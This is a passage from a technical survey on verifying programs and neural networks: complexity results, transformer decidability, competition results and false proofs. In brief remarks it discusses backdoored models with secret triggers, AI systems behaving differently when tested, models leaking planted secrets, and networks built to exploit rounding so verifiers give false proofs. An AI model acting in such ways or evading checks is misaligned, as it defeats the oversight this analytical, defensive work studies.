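Results on industrial code vary widely. According to the full results from SV-COMP (2026), the best tool scored 3,456 out of 4,440 points on one large set of Linux device drivers. On 836 tasks from Intel's TDX module, which protects virtual machines from the computer that hosts them, the best score was 71 out of 1,014. Only three tools, not including UAutomizer, scored above zero on the TDX tasks.

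The competition also asks for certificates, which it calls witnesses. For many kinds of task, a proof earns points only if a separate program confirms its witness, which usually consists of invariants. In 2026 the organisers cut the time for checking such a witness from 15 minutes to 5, to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original task. Several kinds of task, including memory safety, have no suitable witness format yet, so their proofs go unchecked. The checkers also make mistakes, and the top-ranked one wrongly confirmed 11 of the roughly 74,000 witnesses for proofs that it handled.

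### Accepting a probability of failure

Statistical testing needs neither a description of the system's workings nor a model of the world. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3/n, this is about e⁻³, or 5%. After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A bound of 1% takes 300 trials, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

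Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. A system that handles a billion requests a day could meet that bound and still fail on a thousand of them.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases and the cases met in use are independent draws from the same distribution. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Verisig* that the usual bounds on a trained classifier's error rest on assumptions of this kind, and that tight bounds are hard to obtain for deep networks. Testing on fresh cases gives a tighter bound but needs the same assumption.

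The guarantee from random testing fails if an adversary chooses the inputs. Yao's system with a secret trigger would pass three million random tests and then fail every time for an attacker who knew the key. The guarantee also fails if the conditions of use change, for instance when a hospital tests a pump on adults and then uses it on children, or if an AI system can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently. A proof that covers all inputs still holds in all these cases, provided that its premises remain true.

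*Conformal prediction* attaches a margin of error to the forecasts of any model, even a poor one. Suppose a neural network predicts drug levels, and a hospital compares its predictions with measurements from 99 patients it was not trained on. If the hospital sorts the 99 errors by size and uses the 95th smallest as its margin, the prediction for the next patient has at least a 95% probability of being within that margin of the measured level. This holds only if the next patient resembles the earlier 99. The 95% is also an average over patients, so the margin may be too small for most people with a rare condition.

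*Heuristic arguments* estimate a probability from the structure of a system, treating its parts as independent until someone points out a connection. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has tried to make this reasoning precise. It hopes to estimate how often a neural network fails on inputs too rare for random testing to find.

Such an argument suggests that the Goldbach program is safe. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If the primes were otherwise random, an even number just above 4 × 10¹⁸, where the computer searches end, would be the sum of two primes in roughly 10¹⁵ ways. Larger even numbers would have more ways, so an exception is extremely unlikely, though nobody has proved that there is none.

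New information can overturn this kind of estimate, such as when an engineer notices that a pump's controller and its backup valve share a power supply.

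## How hard is it in theory to verify a neural network?

A trained neural network is a program whose numbers come from training rather than from a programmer. A *feedforward* network passes its input through a fixed series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple *activation function* to the result. The network has no loops, so the halting problem does not arise.

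Verifying a neural network is hard because the verifier must prove that a property holds for every possible input. An idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, or reads texts of any length, has infinitely many possible inputs.

### What a verifier asks about a network

*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) defines a *verification query* as a network N and a property P of its input x and output y. Answering the query means determining whether any x and y satisfy both N(x) = y and P(x, y). Usually P describes a violation, in which x lies in some region of inputs and y is unacceptable. Such a pair is then a counterexample, and if none exists, the network meets its specification throughout the region.

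Someone has to write P in mathematical terms. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that defining which images show a dog is extremely hard, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need a network. Other requirements are easier to write down, for example that a small change to an image never changes its label, or that a loan decision ignores a sensitive attribute.

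### Two cases for every ReLU unit

The most common activation function in verification research is ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network sets the infusion pump's rate from a pain score x between 0 and 10, using two ReLU units:

r = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 5)

The requirement D1 is that r is never more than 5. Each unit is either on or off, which gives four cases:

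- If both units are on, x is at least 5 and r = x − (x − 5) = 5.
- If only ReLU(x) is on, x is at most 5 and r = x, so r is at most 5.
- ReLU(x − 5) cannot be on while ReLU(x) is off.
- If both are off, r = 0.

This proves D1. If training had put a weight of 0.9 on the second unit, the rate with both units on would be 0.1x + 4.5. At x = 10 the rate would be 5.5, which violates D1.

Within each case the network is a linear function, so linear programming can check for a violation in polynomial time. But n units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, so checking them all is feasible only for small networks.

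A much faster method that works for every network probably doesn't exist, because finding a violation is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because linear programming can confirm a violation once we know which units are on. It is as hard as anything in NP because a network can encode any logical formula that joins clauses such as "a or not-b or c" with "and", and deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies such a formula is NP-complete. The following network encodes such a formula, with one input between 0 and 1 for each of the formula's n variables.

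1. For each input x, two units compute ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x). This is the distance from x to ½, and it reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is 0 or 1.
2. For each clause, one unit computes how far the clause is from being true. For "a or not-b or c" it is ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
3. The output is the sum of the distances minus the sum of the clause values.

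The output is at most n/2, and it equals n/2 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. So a verifier that could decide whether the output always stays below n/2 could also decide whether the formula has a solution.

Großmann credits the NP-completeness result to Guy Katz and colleagues, who published it in 2017. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer, like the one above.

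Proving that a network has no violation is coNP-complete. One input is enough to demonstrate a violation, but unless NP equals coNP, some safe networks have no polynomial-length proof of safety, whatever form the proofs take. For those networks, even checking a proof could take too long. This is a finite version of the asymmetry in "never" rules, where evidence can confirm every violation but not every case of compliance.

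A more elaborate output condition doesn't make verification fundamentally harder. Isac and colleagues proved that if the condition combines linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", a verifier can build it into the network and check only whether a single output reaches a threshold. ReLU units can do this because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. The maximum of two numbers represents "or" because it is at least 0 when either number is, and the minimum represents "and" because it is at least 0 when both are.

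### Smooth activation functions and Tarski's question

Some networks use smooth curves instead of ReLU. The sigmoid, eᶻ/(eᶻ + 1), rises from 0 to 1, and tanh rises from −1 to 1. Splitting into cases doesn't help because no part of either curve is straight. Tarski's decision method for real arithmetic doesn't apply directly because it doesn't cover exponentials.

In the 1950s Tarski asked whether real arithmetic remains decidable with the function eˣ added. Isac and colleagues proved that this question is equivalent to whether an algorithm can settle every query about networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic unit, ln(ReLU(z) + 1).

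A method for deciding Tarski's arithmetic with exponentials would also decide verification queries, because a query states that some real numbers satisfy certain equations, and a sigmoid unit contributes the equation y(eᶻ + 1) = eᶻ. The converse requires queries to express multiplication and exponentials using units that only add and apply fixed curves. Logarithms make this possible because, for positive numbers, c = ab exactly when ln c = ln a + ln b, and y = eᶻ exactly when ln y = z.

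Tarski's question was still open in September 2026, when *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) listed decidability as a conjecture. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in the 1990s that the answer is yes if *Schanuel's conjecture* is true. Roughly, this conjecture states that the only polynomial equations exponentials satisfy are those that follow from rules such as eᵃ⁺ᵇ = eᵃeᵇ. If Schanuel's conjecture holds, a suitable list of axioms settles every statement of the arithmetic, so a program can go through all proofs until it finds one of the statement or of its negation. The search always stops, but this argument gives no limit on how long it takes.

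Ivanov and colleagues found a class of sigmoid networks that can be verified without assuming any conjecture. These networks have one hidden layer and take inputs from fixed intervals, and certain exponentials of their constants and interval limits must be rational. The inputs appear only inside exponentials, so a verifier can replace eˣ with a new variable w, which turns e²ˣ into w², and then use Tarski's method. With a second hidden layer, the sigmoid outputs of the first appear inside new exponentials, and the replacement no longer works.

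The problem is also decidable if a small error is allowed. Isac and colleagues cite a result that deciding whether an output can reach a given value, within an error tolerance ε, is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks. Tarski's question therefore matters only for exact answers about networks that compute with exact real numbers, which no physical computer does.

### Transformers that read texts of any length

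Large language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. Its attention layers move information between positions by computing scores for the other positions, then averaging their numbers weighted by those scores. The same learned weights work for text of any length, so a verification query may cover infinitely many texts even though each run of the model stops.

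*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a transformer encoder accepts at least one text. An encoder reads a text and gives one answer without writing more text. This basic question is undecidable for encoders with exact arithmetic, position information that includes running totals, and attention that averages over only the highest-scoring positions.

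The proof uses tiling puzzles, in which the edges of neighbouring tiles must match. Each row of tiles can represent one step of a Turing machine, and the matching rules force each row to follow from the previous one. The text lists the tiles, and the encoder accepts it if they all match. The encoder only has to check a transcript of the Turing machine's run, not run the machine itself. No algorithm can decide whether there is a transcript that the encoder would accept.

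Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, proved undecidability for a much simpler model, with two attention layers and no information about the order of the tokens. The model can use either *softmax* attention, which gives every position some weight, or attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions. Undecidability arises because attention can multiply. Suppose a text of n tokens contains x copies of the token a and y copies of b. One layer of equal-weight attention gives every position the fraction y/n. If each a passes on this fraction in the next layer and every other token passes on 0, the average is xy/n².

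Such a transformer can therefore test whether the letter counts in a text solve a polynomial equation. For example, if x is the number of a's and y is the number of b's, a text with three a's and two b's passes the test for x² − 2y² = 1. No algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers, so no algorithm can decide, for every such transformer, whether there is a text that passes its test.

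### What fixed precision changes

Both undecidability results need numbers whose precision grows with the text, but it is enough for the number of bits to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. With a fixed number of bits, a fraction such as 1/n rounds to 0 once the text is long enough, and the transformer can no longer count correctly.

Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a stored state, show the same effect. Bollig's lecture notes cover a proof that it is undecidable whether a recurrent network accepts at least one text. But if the state consists of D numbers of k bits each, the network is a finite automaton with at most 2ᵏᴰ states, and a verifier can search them all.

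Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved that the query becomes decidable for encoders with fixed-width arithmetic. If the position information is periodic, as it often is in practice, the problem is in NEXPTIME, meaning that a solver that always guesses correctly needs at most exponential time. The problem is NEXPTIME-hard if developers may choose any position information.

*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies *unique-hard* attention, in which each position copies only from the other position with the highest score, and ties go to the leftmost or the rightmost. Softmax attention can behave the same way when its precision is limited. In a construction from *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026), the gaps between scores are so large that every weight but one rounds to 0.

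Deciding whether a transformer with unique-hard attention accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, so it takes exponential memory in the worst case. The same is true of deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts, which a developer might want to check for a model and its compressed copy. Both results also hold with fixed precision.

Verification is hard because a small transformer can count through a very long text. For example, a transformer can be built to accept only texts of 16 blocks, numbered from 0000 to 1111 in binary. Each block has a letter, and only certain letters may follow one another. The transformer uses attention to find the previous block and check that the number has gone up by one. Each extra bit doubles the number of blocks but adds little to the transformer's size. By arranging such blocks in rows, Bergsträßer and colleagues built transformers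 of size polynomial in n whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) tokens.

### Which assumptions fit a deployed model

A deployed language model has fixed precision, so the undecidability results do not apply to a single run of it. It also has a *context window*, a limit on how many tokens it can read. The EXPSPACE result is for models without this limit. For n = 10, the shortest accepted text would have at least 10³⁰⁸ tokens, far more than any context window can hold.

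Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange showed that the query is decidable for any computable encoder, whatever its precision, if the length of the text is limited. Its complexity depends on how the limit counts toward the size of the problem. The query is NP-complete if a limit of a million tokens counts as size one million, and NEXPTIME-complete if it counts only as the seven digits needed to write it. Trying every text is infeasible either way, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000,000 texts of a million tokens.

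*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) studies the setting closest to actual use. Feng and Stiller limit the length of prompts and answers, and ask whether any prompt makes a model reveal protected content. A judge program decides which answers count as leaks. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, finding a leak is NP-complete and certifying that there is none is coNP-complete.

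Most chatbots choose their tokens partly at random, which makes certification harder. Suppose the requirement is that no prompt causes a leak with probability above 1%. Even for a single prompt, the exact probability may depend on exponentially many sequences of random choices. Certifying the limit for all prompts is complete for coNP^PP, which is coNP with access to a device that solves such counting problems in one step. If the only randomness is one final draw from a table that the model has computed, the problem is again in coNP.

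Feng and Stiller also found a case that takes polynomial time. The model has one attention *head*, meaning one set of scores, and chooses between a harmless token and a leaking one. It leaks when β + A/B is positive, where β is a constant, and A and B are sums with one term per input token. Since B is positive, this is equivalent to βB + A > 0, and βB + A is also a sum with one term per token. A verifier can therefore choose the worst token for each position separately and check whether the total is positive. With two heads, removing the fractions multiplies sums together, so the worst token in one position depends on the tokens in other positions. Certification is coNP-complete in this case and for two attention layers with one head each, whereas large language models have many heads and dozens of layers.

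| Network | Assumptions | Deciding whether a violation exists |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, feedforward | Exact arithmetic, linear conditions | NP-complete |
| ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and logarithmic units | Exact real numbers | Open; decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true |
| Sigmoid or ReLU | Error tolerance ε | NP-complete |
| Transformer encoder with rich position information | Precision grows with the text, any length | Undecidable |
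| Two-layer softmax or average-hard transformer | Precision grows with the text, any length | Undecidable |
| Transformer encoder with periodic position information | Fixed precision, any length | In NEXPTIME |
| Unique-hard transformer | Exact fractions or fixed precision, any length | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Language model without randomness | Limited prompts and answers | NP-complete |
| Language model with random sampling | Limited prompts and answers, exact limit on probability | NP^PP-complete |

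These are worst-case results, and a particular model may be much easier to verify. If the set of prompts is small enough, a verifier can try them all. Feng and Stiller trained models on planted secrets and recorded the answers to all 4,096 prompts in a set. In 30 cases a model leaked its secret on at least one prompt. On average, a random test of 256 prompts would miss every leak in 41% of those cases.

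They also ran prompts singly and in batches. In one of 48 cases, the model leaked with one method and not at all with the other. Bergsträßer and colleagues explain that such differences can arise because rounded addition can give different results when the order changes. A proof about a fixed-precision model therefore has to specify the order of the model's operations, so the description D must include both the model's weights and the software that runs it.

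### What an agent loop adds

A language model writes an answer by running its network once for each token and adding the new token to the text it reads. If that text has no length limit, the model can use it as memory. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) reports a proof that a transformer that writes intermediate tokens before its answer can simulate any Turing machine, given unlimited precision. Simulating T steps takes a number of tokens proportional to T and precision that grows with the logarithm of T. In the construction from *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025), a token can record one move of a machine whose memory consists of counters, so the tokens written so far determine what each counter holds.

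A finite context window prevents a model on its own from simulating every Turing machine, but an *agent* can get around this limit. An agent is a model in a loop with a program that runs the tools it requests and returns the results. The agent may replace a long history with a summary and continue from there. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows how a summary can store a Turing machine's tapes and the positions of its heads. When the tapes outgrow the context window, the agent can keep them in files and read one part at a time.

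An agent that runs a neural network in a loop with unlimited external storage can carry out any computation, even though the network itself is finite and fixed. A Turing machine does the same with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. Agarwal placed deployed language models outside the undecidable class, but an agent that combines one with unlimited external storage is back in that class. No algorithm can then decide, for every such agent and task, whether the agent will ever take a forbidden action.

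Real storage is finite, so a verification algorithm exists, but the number of possible states of a one-terabyte disk has over two trillion digits. A tool that runs code can cause the same difficulty even if the network only copies a user's program into it.

When an agent uses tools, the proof also has to account for the outside world. For a single run, a verifier can consider every possible input, whatever its source. In a loop, the agent's actions affect what it reads next, so K needs premises about how websites, databases and people respond. A verifier could avoid these premises by allowing every possible response, but those responses would include a bank's server reporting a false balance, and many useful agents would fail the check.

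Ivanov and colleagues combine a network that controls a physical device with equations for the device's surroundings in a hybrid automaton. No algorithm can check every such automaton, but checking a property of a single run of the network is sometimes enough to verify the whole control loop. If a verifier proves that, for any input, the network never lets the pump raise a patient's drug level by more than 5 units an hour, the earlier barrier-function proof still applies, and the level never exceeds 5 however many times the network runs.

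## What have neural network verifiers proved in practice?

Verifying a neural network takes exponential time in the worst case, but verifiers settle many real queries in seconds. They calculate limits on what each unit can output and split the problem into cases only where those limits are too loose.

### Bounds and cases on a small network

This network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

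- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ − h₂

The specification is that y is never below −0.5.

*Bound propagation* carries ranges of possible values forward through the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. That puts y between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2, which doesn't prove the property because the range includes values below −0.5. The lower limit is too low, because y can be −1 only if h₁ is 0, which requires both inputs to be 0, and h₂ is 1, which requires x₁ to be 1.

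*Branch and bound* splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Here the verifier splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.

So y is never negative, and the network meets its specification. In the first case, the verifier has to keep the formulas for h₁ and h₂, because their separate ranges would still allow y = −1. It doesn't need to split on h₁, because x₁ + x₂ is never negative. In larger networks too, a verifier can avoid splitting on any unit whose input has a fixed sign, and it can stop splitting a case once the bounds are enough to decide it.

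The best tools also keep formulas for units they haven't split, by drawing a straight line above the ReLU curve and another below it. When z = x₁ − x₂ runs from −1 to 1, ReLU(z) rises from 0 to 1 and never goes above the straight line between those endpoints, so h₂ ≤ (z + 1)/2. Therefore

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2 ≥ −1/2.

This proves the specification without any split. Proving the stronger requirement that y is never negative would still need the two cases.

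The leading tool, α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), combines linear bounds of this kind with branch and bound and runs many cases at once on a graphics processor. α is the slope of the lower line. ReLU(z) is at least αz for any α from 0 to 1, and the tool adjusts α to get the tightest result.

The β lets the tool use the assumption that defines a case. Suppose the requirement is that y exceeds x₁ by at most 1. When x₁ ≥ x₂, y − x₁ equals 2x₂ − x₁. This expression reaches 2 at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, but that point violates x₁ ≥ x₂. Since x₁ − x₂ is never negative in this case, adding β(x₁ − x₂) with β ≥ 0 never lowers the expression. With β = 1 the sum is x₂, which is at most 1, so y − x₁ is also at most 1.

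### The 2025 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that has compared neural network verifiers since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and all tools run on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong verdict. The best tool on each benchmark (a set of related instances) scores 100, and the others score in proportion to their points.

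For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample.

Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. Its regular track had 16 benchmarks with 2,699 instances.

| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Penalised verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 (95%) | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 (90%) | 5 |
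| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 (78%) | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 (69%) | 2 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 (41%) | 0 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 (59%) | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 (53%) | 55 |

The 95% counts violations as well as proofs, and 1,082 of the winner's 2,575 verdicts were counterexamples. A single benchmark of text classifiers, with about 4,000 parameters each, supplied 1,080 of the 2,699 instances. The winning team had proposed or helped to propose four of the 16 benchmarks, though the participants voted on which ones to include.

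An instance's difficulty depends only loosely on the size of the network. The table shows how α,β-CROWN performed on five of the 2025 benchmarks, including two from a second, optional track.

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers, which classify images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
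| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| Generators of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

The result for VGG16, the largest network, is less impressive than it looks because some of its 18 queries let only a single pixel change. The image generators are also large, but only five numbers control what they produce. The vision transformers were much smaller and had the lowest success rate of the five, even though their designers had made them easier to verify by using only two or three layers and replacing one of the usual operations with a simpler one.

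Verifiers have improved considerably on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each of which has 300 units. When researchers first verified these networks, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per run.

Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that units with a fixed sign become units whose sign can vary. In the small network above, one could replace h₁, which always equals x₁ + x₂, with 1 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). The output is the same for every input, but the verifier now has two more units it may need to split. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the ReluSplitter instances in 2025.

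### The 2026 results

The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools and 3,373 instances in the regular track. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 instances, or 94%. Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second with 92% and no penalties. Its two developers made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

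A deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting the problem into cases. It solved 46% of the instances, which gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound adds.

The benchmarks change each year, so the overall percentages aren't comparable. α,β-CROWN showed no sign of progress on the vision transformers, solving 125 of 200 instances in 2025 and 123 of 200 in 2026. By contrast, four tools solved every instance of a benchmark that encodes logical formulas with up to 100 variables as networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does.

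Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. A 2026 benchmark uses six image classifiers trained this way, four of them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. A network's *certified accuracy* is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no permitted change alters the answer. When each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, could change by up to 2, the best CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 66%, and it classified 84% of unchanged images correctly. For changes of up to 8, the best certified accuracy was 35%, from a network that classified only 57% of unchanged images correctly. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of unchanged images correctly.

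Even with this training, 2,994 of 60,000 verification runs on the six networks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds. On one of the wider networks, 14% of runs were unfinished.

### What the specifications require

Most of the image benchmarks check *local robustness*. The specification takes one image, allows every pixel to change by a small amount, and requires the label to stay the same. For the vision transformers, each colour value could change by one step out of 255. A proof covers every image within those limits, but not a different photograph of the same object.

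The permitted changes can be very small. In MetaRoom, a benchmark about indoor robots, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot driving around a room moves its camera much further.

The text benchmark, safeNLP, comes closer to how people use chatbots. One of its two classifiers detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical queries. The designers produced variants of each sentence using typing errors, word changes and paraphrases, then converted every variant into a list of 30 numbers. The specification requires the classifier to give the right answer throughout the smallest box that contains all those lists.

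In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 safeNLP specifications and found counterexamples to the other 662. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers only the points in the box, so it may not apply to a new paraphrase, and it leaves out the language model that turns sentences into numbers. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in larger systems, but the filters' guarantees would have the same gaps.

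Some specifications are closer to what an engineer would want. One of Guy Katz and colleagues' ACAS Xu properties requires that the network never advise that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A power-grid benchmark checks that a network's proposed settings violate physical limits by no more than a set tolerance. People can write such requirements because the inputs and outputs are physical quantities with known meanings. None of the benchmarks has a specification like "this model is safe", and proving thousands of robustness properties doesn't prove that a model is safe.

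### Networks that control physical systems

A controller acts repeatedly, and each action affects its next input. A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for neural controllers, in which tools calculate bounds on the states that the whole system can reach over time. Errors in these bounds compound, so if a tool overestimates the range of a car's possible positions by 1% at every step, the range is about 2.7 times too wide after 100 steps.

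Proving an invariant avoids this accumulation. The cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP combines a controller, a model of the system and a learned safety certificate in one network. The verifier must show that the certificate marks only acceptable states as safe, and that each step from a state marked safe leads to another such state. This is the same kind of argument as for the infusion pump's controller. In both years, α,β-CROWN settled all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. The systems have two to six state variables, and the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters.

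These proofs depend on the model of the physical system. In another benchmark, the verifier has to prove that a small drone settles at a resting point. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the model of the drone's motion is itself a neural network, trained to approximate the real equations. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 specifications and refuted the rest. Applying those proofs to a real drone would still require showing that the approximation is close enough.

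### False proofs

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but VNN-COMP has no such check for proofs. Some tools can produce certificates, and the organisers hope to require them eventually. For now, the competition detects a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or the designers already know the answer.

The SoundnessBench benchmark tests verifiers for false proofs, using networks with hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods tend to miss. All 50 of its instances in 2025 had a counterexample, and α,β-CROWN found every one. CORA reported 18 false proofs and NeuralSAT reported 12.

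These 30 false proofs earned points under the main scoring rules. Under an alternative rule that tolerates an error of one in a million in the network's output, CORA lost 18 proofs and NeuralSAT lost 12. This is probably because the counterexamples narrowly missed the threshold when the organisers reran them on their own computers.

The same problem affected a benchmark of 200 image-classification instances. The main scoring credited NNV with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples, a total of 219, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19 instances. The alternative rule penalised NNV for 19 wrong verdicts, and NNV's score on the benchmark fell from 100 to 0. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the wrong verdicts.

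SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the extremes for violations, and reports "proved" if it finds none. It isn't designed to give real proofs, and its developer describes these verdicts as unsound but high-confidence. On safeNLP in 2025, it reported 795 instances as proved, while α,β-CROWN proved 433 and found counterexamples for all the others.

Other errors were ordinary bugs. In 2026 a tool called Agate received 955 penalties, many because a last-minute bug had corrupted its counterexamples. A bug that corrupts counterexamples is easy to notice, unlike one that produces false proofs.

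A 2026 result from a tool called ACT remains hard to judge because nobody checked its proofs. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. On another image benchmark, ACT proved 35 specifications and α,β-CROWN proved 127. The transformer benchmark's designers had removed the instances for which a strong search found counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT's proofs earned full points because no tool found a counterexample to them.

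### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

Most verifiers reason about networks as if they computed with exact real numbers, but computers round. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216 because the format has too few digits to store the correct answer. So if a = 16,777,216, (a + 1) − a gives 0 and (a − a) + 1 gives 1, although both equal 1 in exact arithmetic. A network that behaves safely when this result is 1 and dangerously when it is 0 could therefore be correctly proved safe for exact numbers, yet behave dangerously on a computer that calculates in the first order.

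*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents a way to use floating-point error to find inputs that expose false proofs from two verifiers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

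Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, even though the verifier itself rounds. It is practically sound if its bounds contain whatever the deployed network outputs after rounding. They argue that practical soundness takes much more computation, partly because the software may add numbers in any order, and there are about 34 million ways to add ten numbers.

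Somebody has to design such a network deliberately, so the attack matters most when a developer verifies a network from a supplier it doesn't trust. For other networks, a safety margin may be enough. If rounding can change y by at most 0.01, a proof that the exact y is at least −0.49 guarantees that the computed y is at least −0.5. This requires a proven limit on the rounding error, and in the example with a = 16,777,216 the error is as large as the answer.

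Rounding also affects networks that weren't designed as attacks. The organisers of the 2025 competition found counterexamples that worked on one kind of hardware and failed on another, so in 2026 they ran every counterexample with the same version of the software. A counterexample that missed the threshold by at most 0.0001 still earned points, but it didn't count as evidence against another tool's proof.

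That compromise lets contradictory verdicts both count. On 50 instances about cruise control in cars, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, and PyRAT and Vibecheck each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one instance counted as both proved and violated.

### Attempts on language models

Attention makes language models hard to bound, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose an attention weight lies between 0 and 1 and the value it multiplies lies between −1 and 1. When the weight is ½ and the value is 0, the product is 0, but even the best linear bounds allow anything from −½ to ½. Errors like this build up over many positions and layers.

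*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) tightens verifiers' bounds by optimising the softmax function exactly. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) uses abstraction refinement, which starts with a loose over-approximation and tightens it where a proof fails.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The method is meant to certify that the model's choice of next token stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the input. It approximates the network near one input with a linear function and adds a safety margin for the approximation error.

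With a margin of 1.5 times the estimated error, some certificates were false. With a margin of 2, no certificate was false in 450 test cases on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but the share of cases certified fell from 54% to 40% at one size of change. The margin was chosen because no test failed, so the method is closer to careful testing than to a sound proof.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues trained small transformers with one attention layer to output the largest of a few numbers, then proved lower bounds on the transformers' accuracy. With four positions and 64 possible numbers, there are about 16.8 million inputs, so a computer can test them all. A proof can be much shorter if it uses the network's method, which is to give most attention to the largest number and copy it. For each possible largest number, a program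 can then calculate how much the smaller numbers could disturb the answer at worst, without listing every combination.

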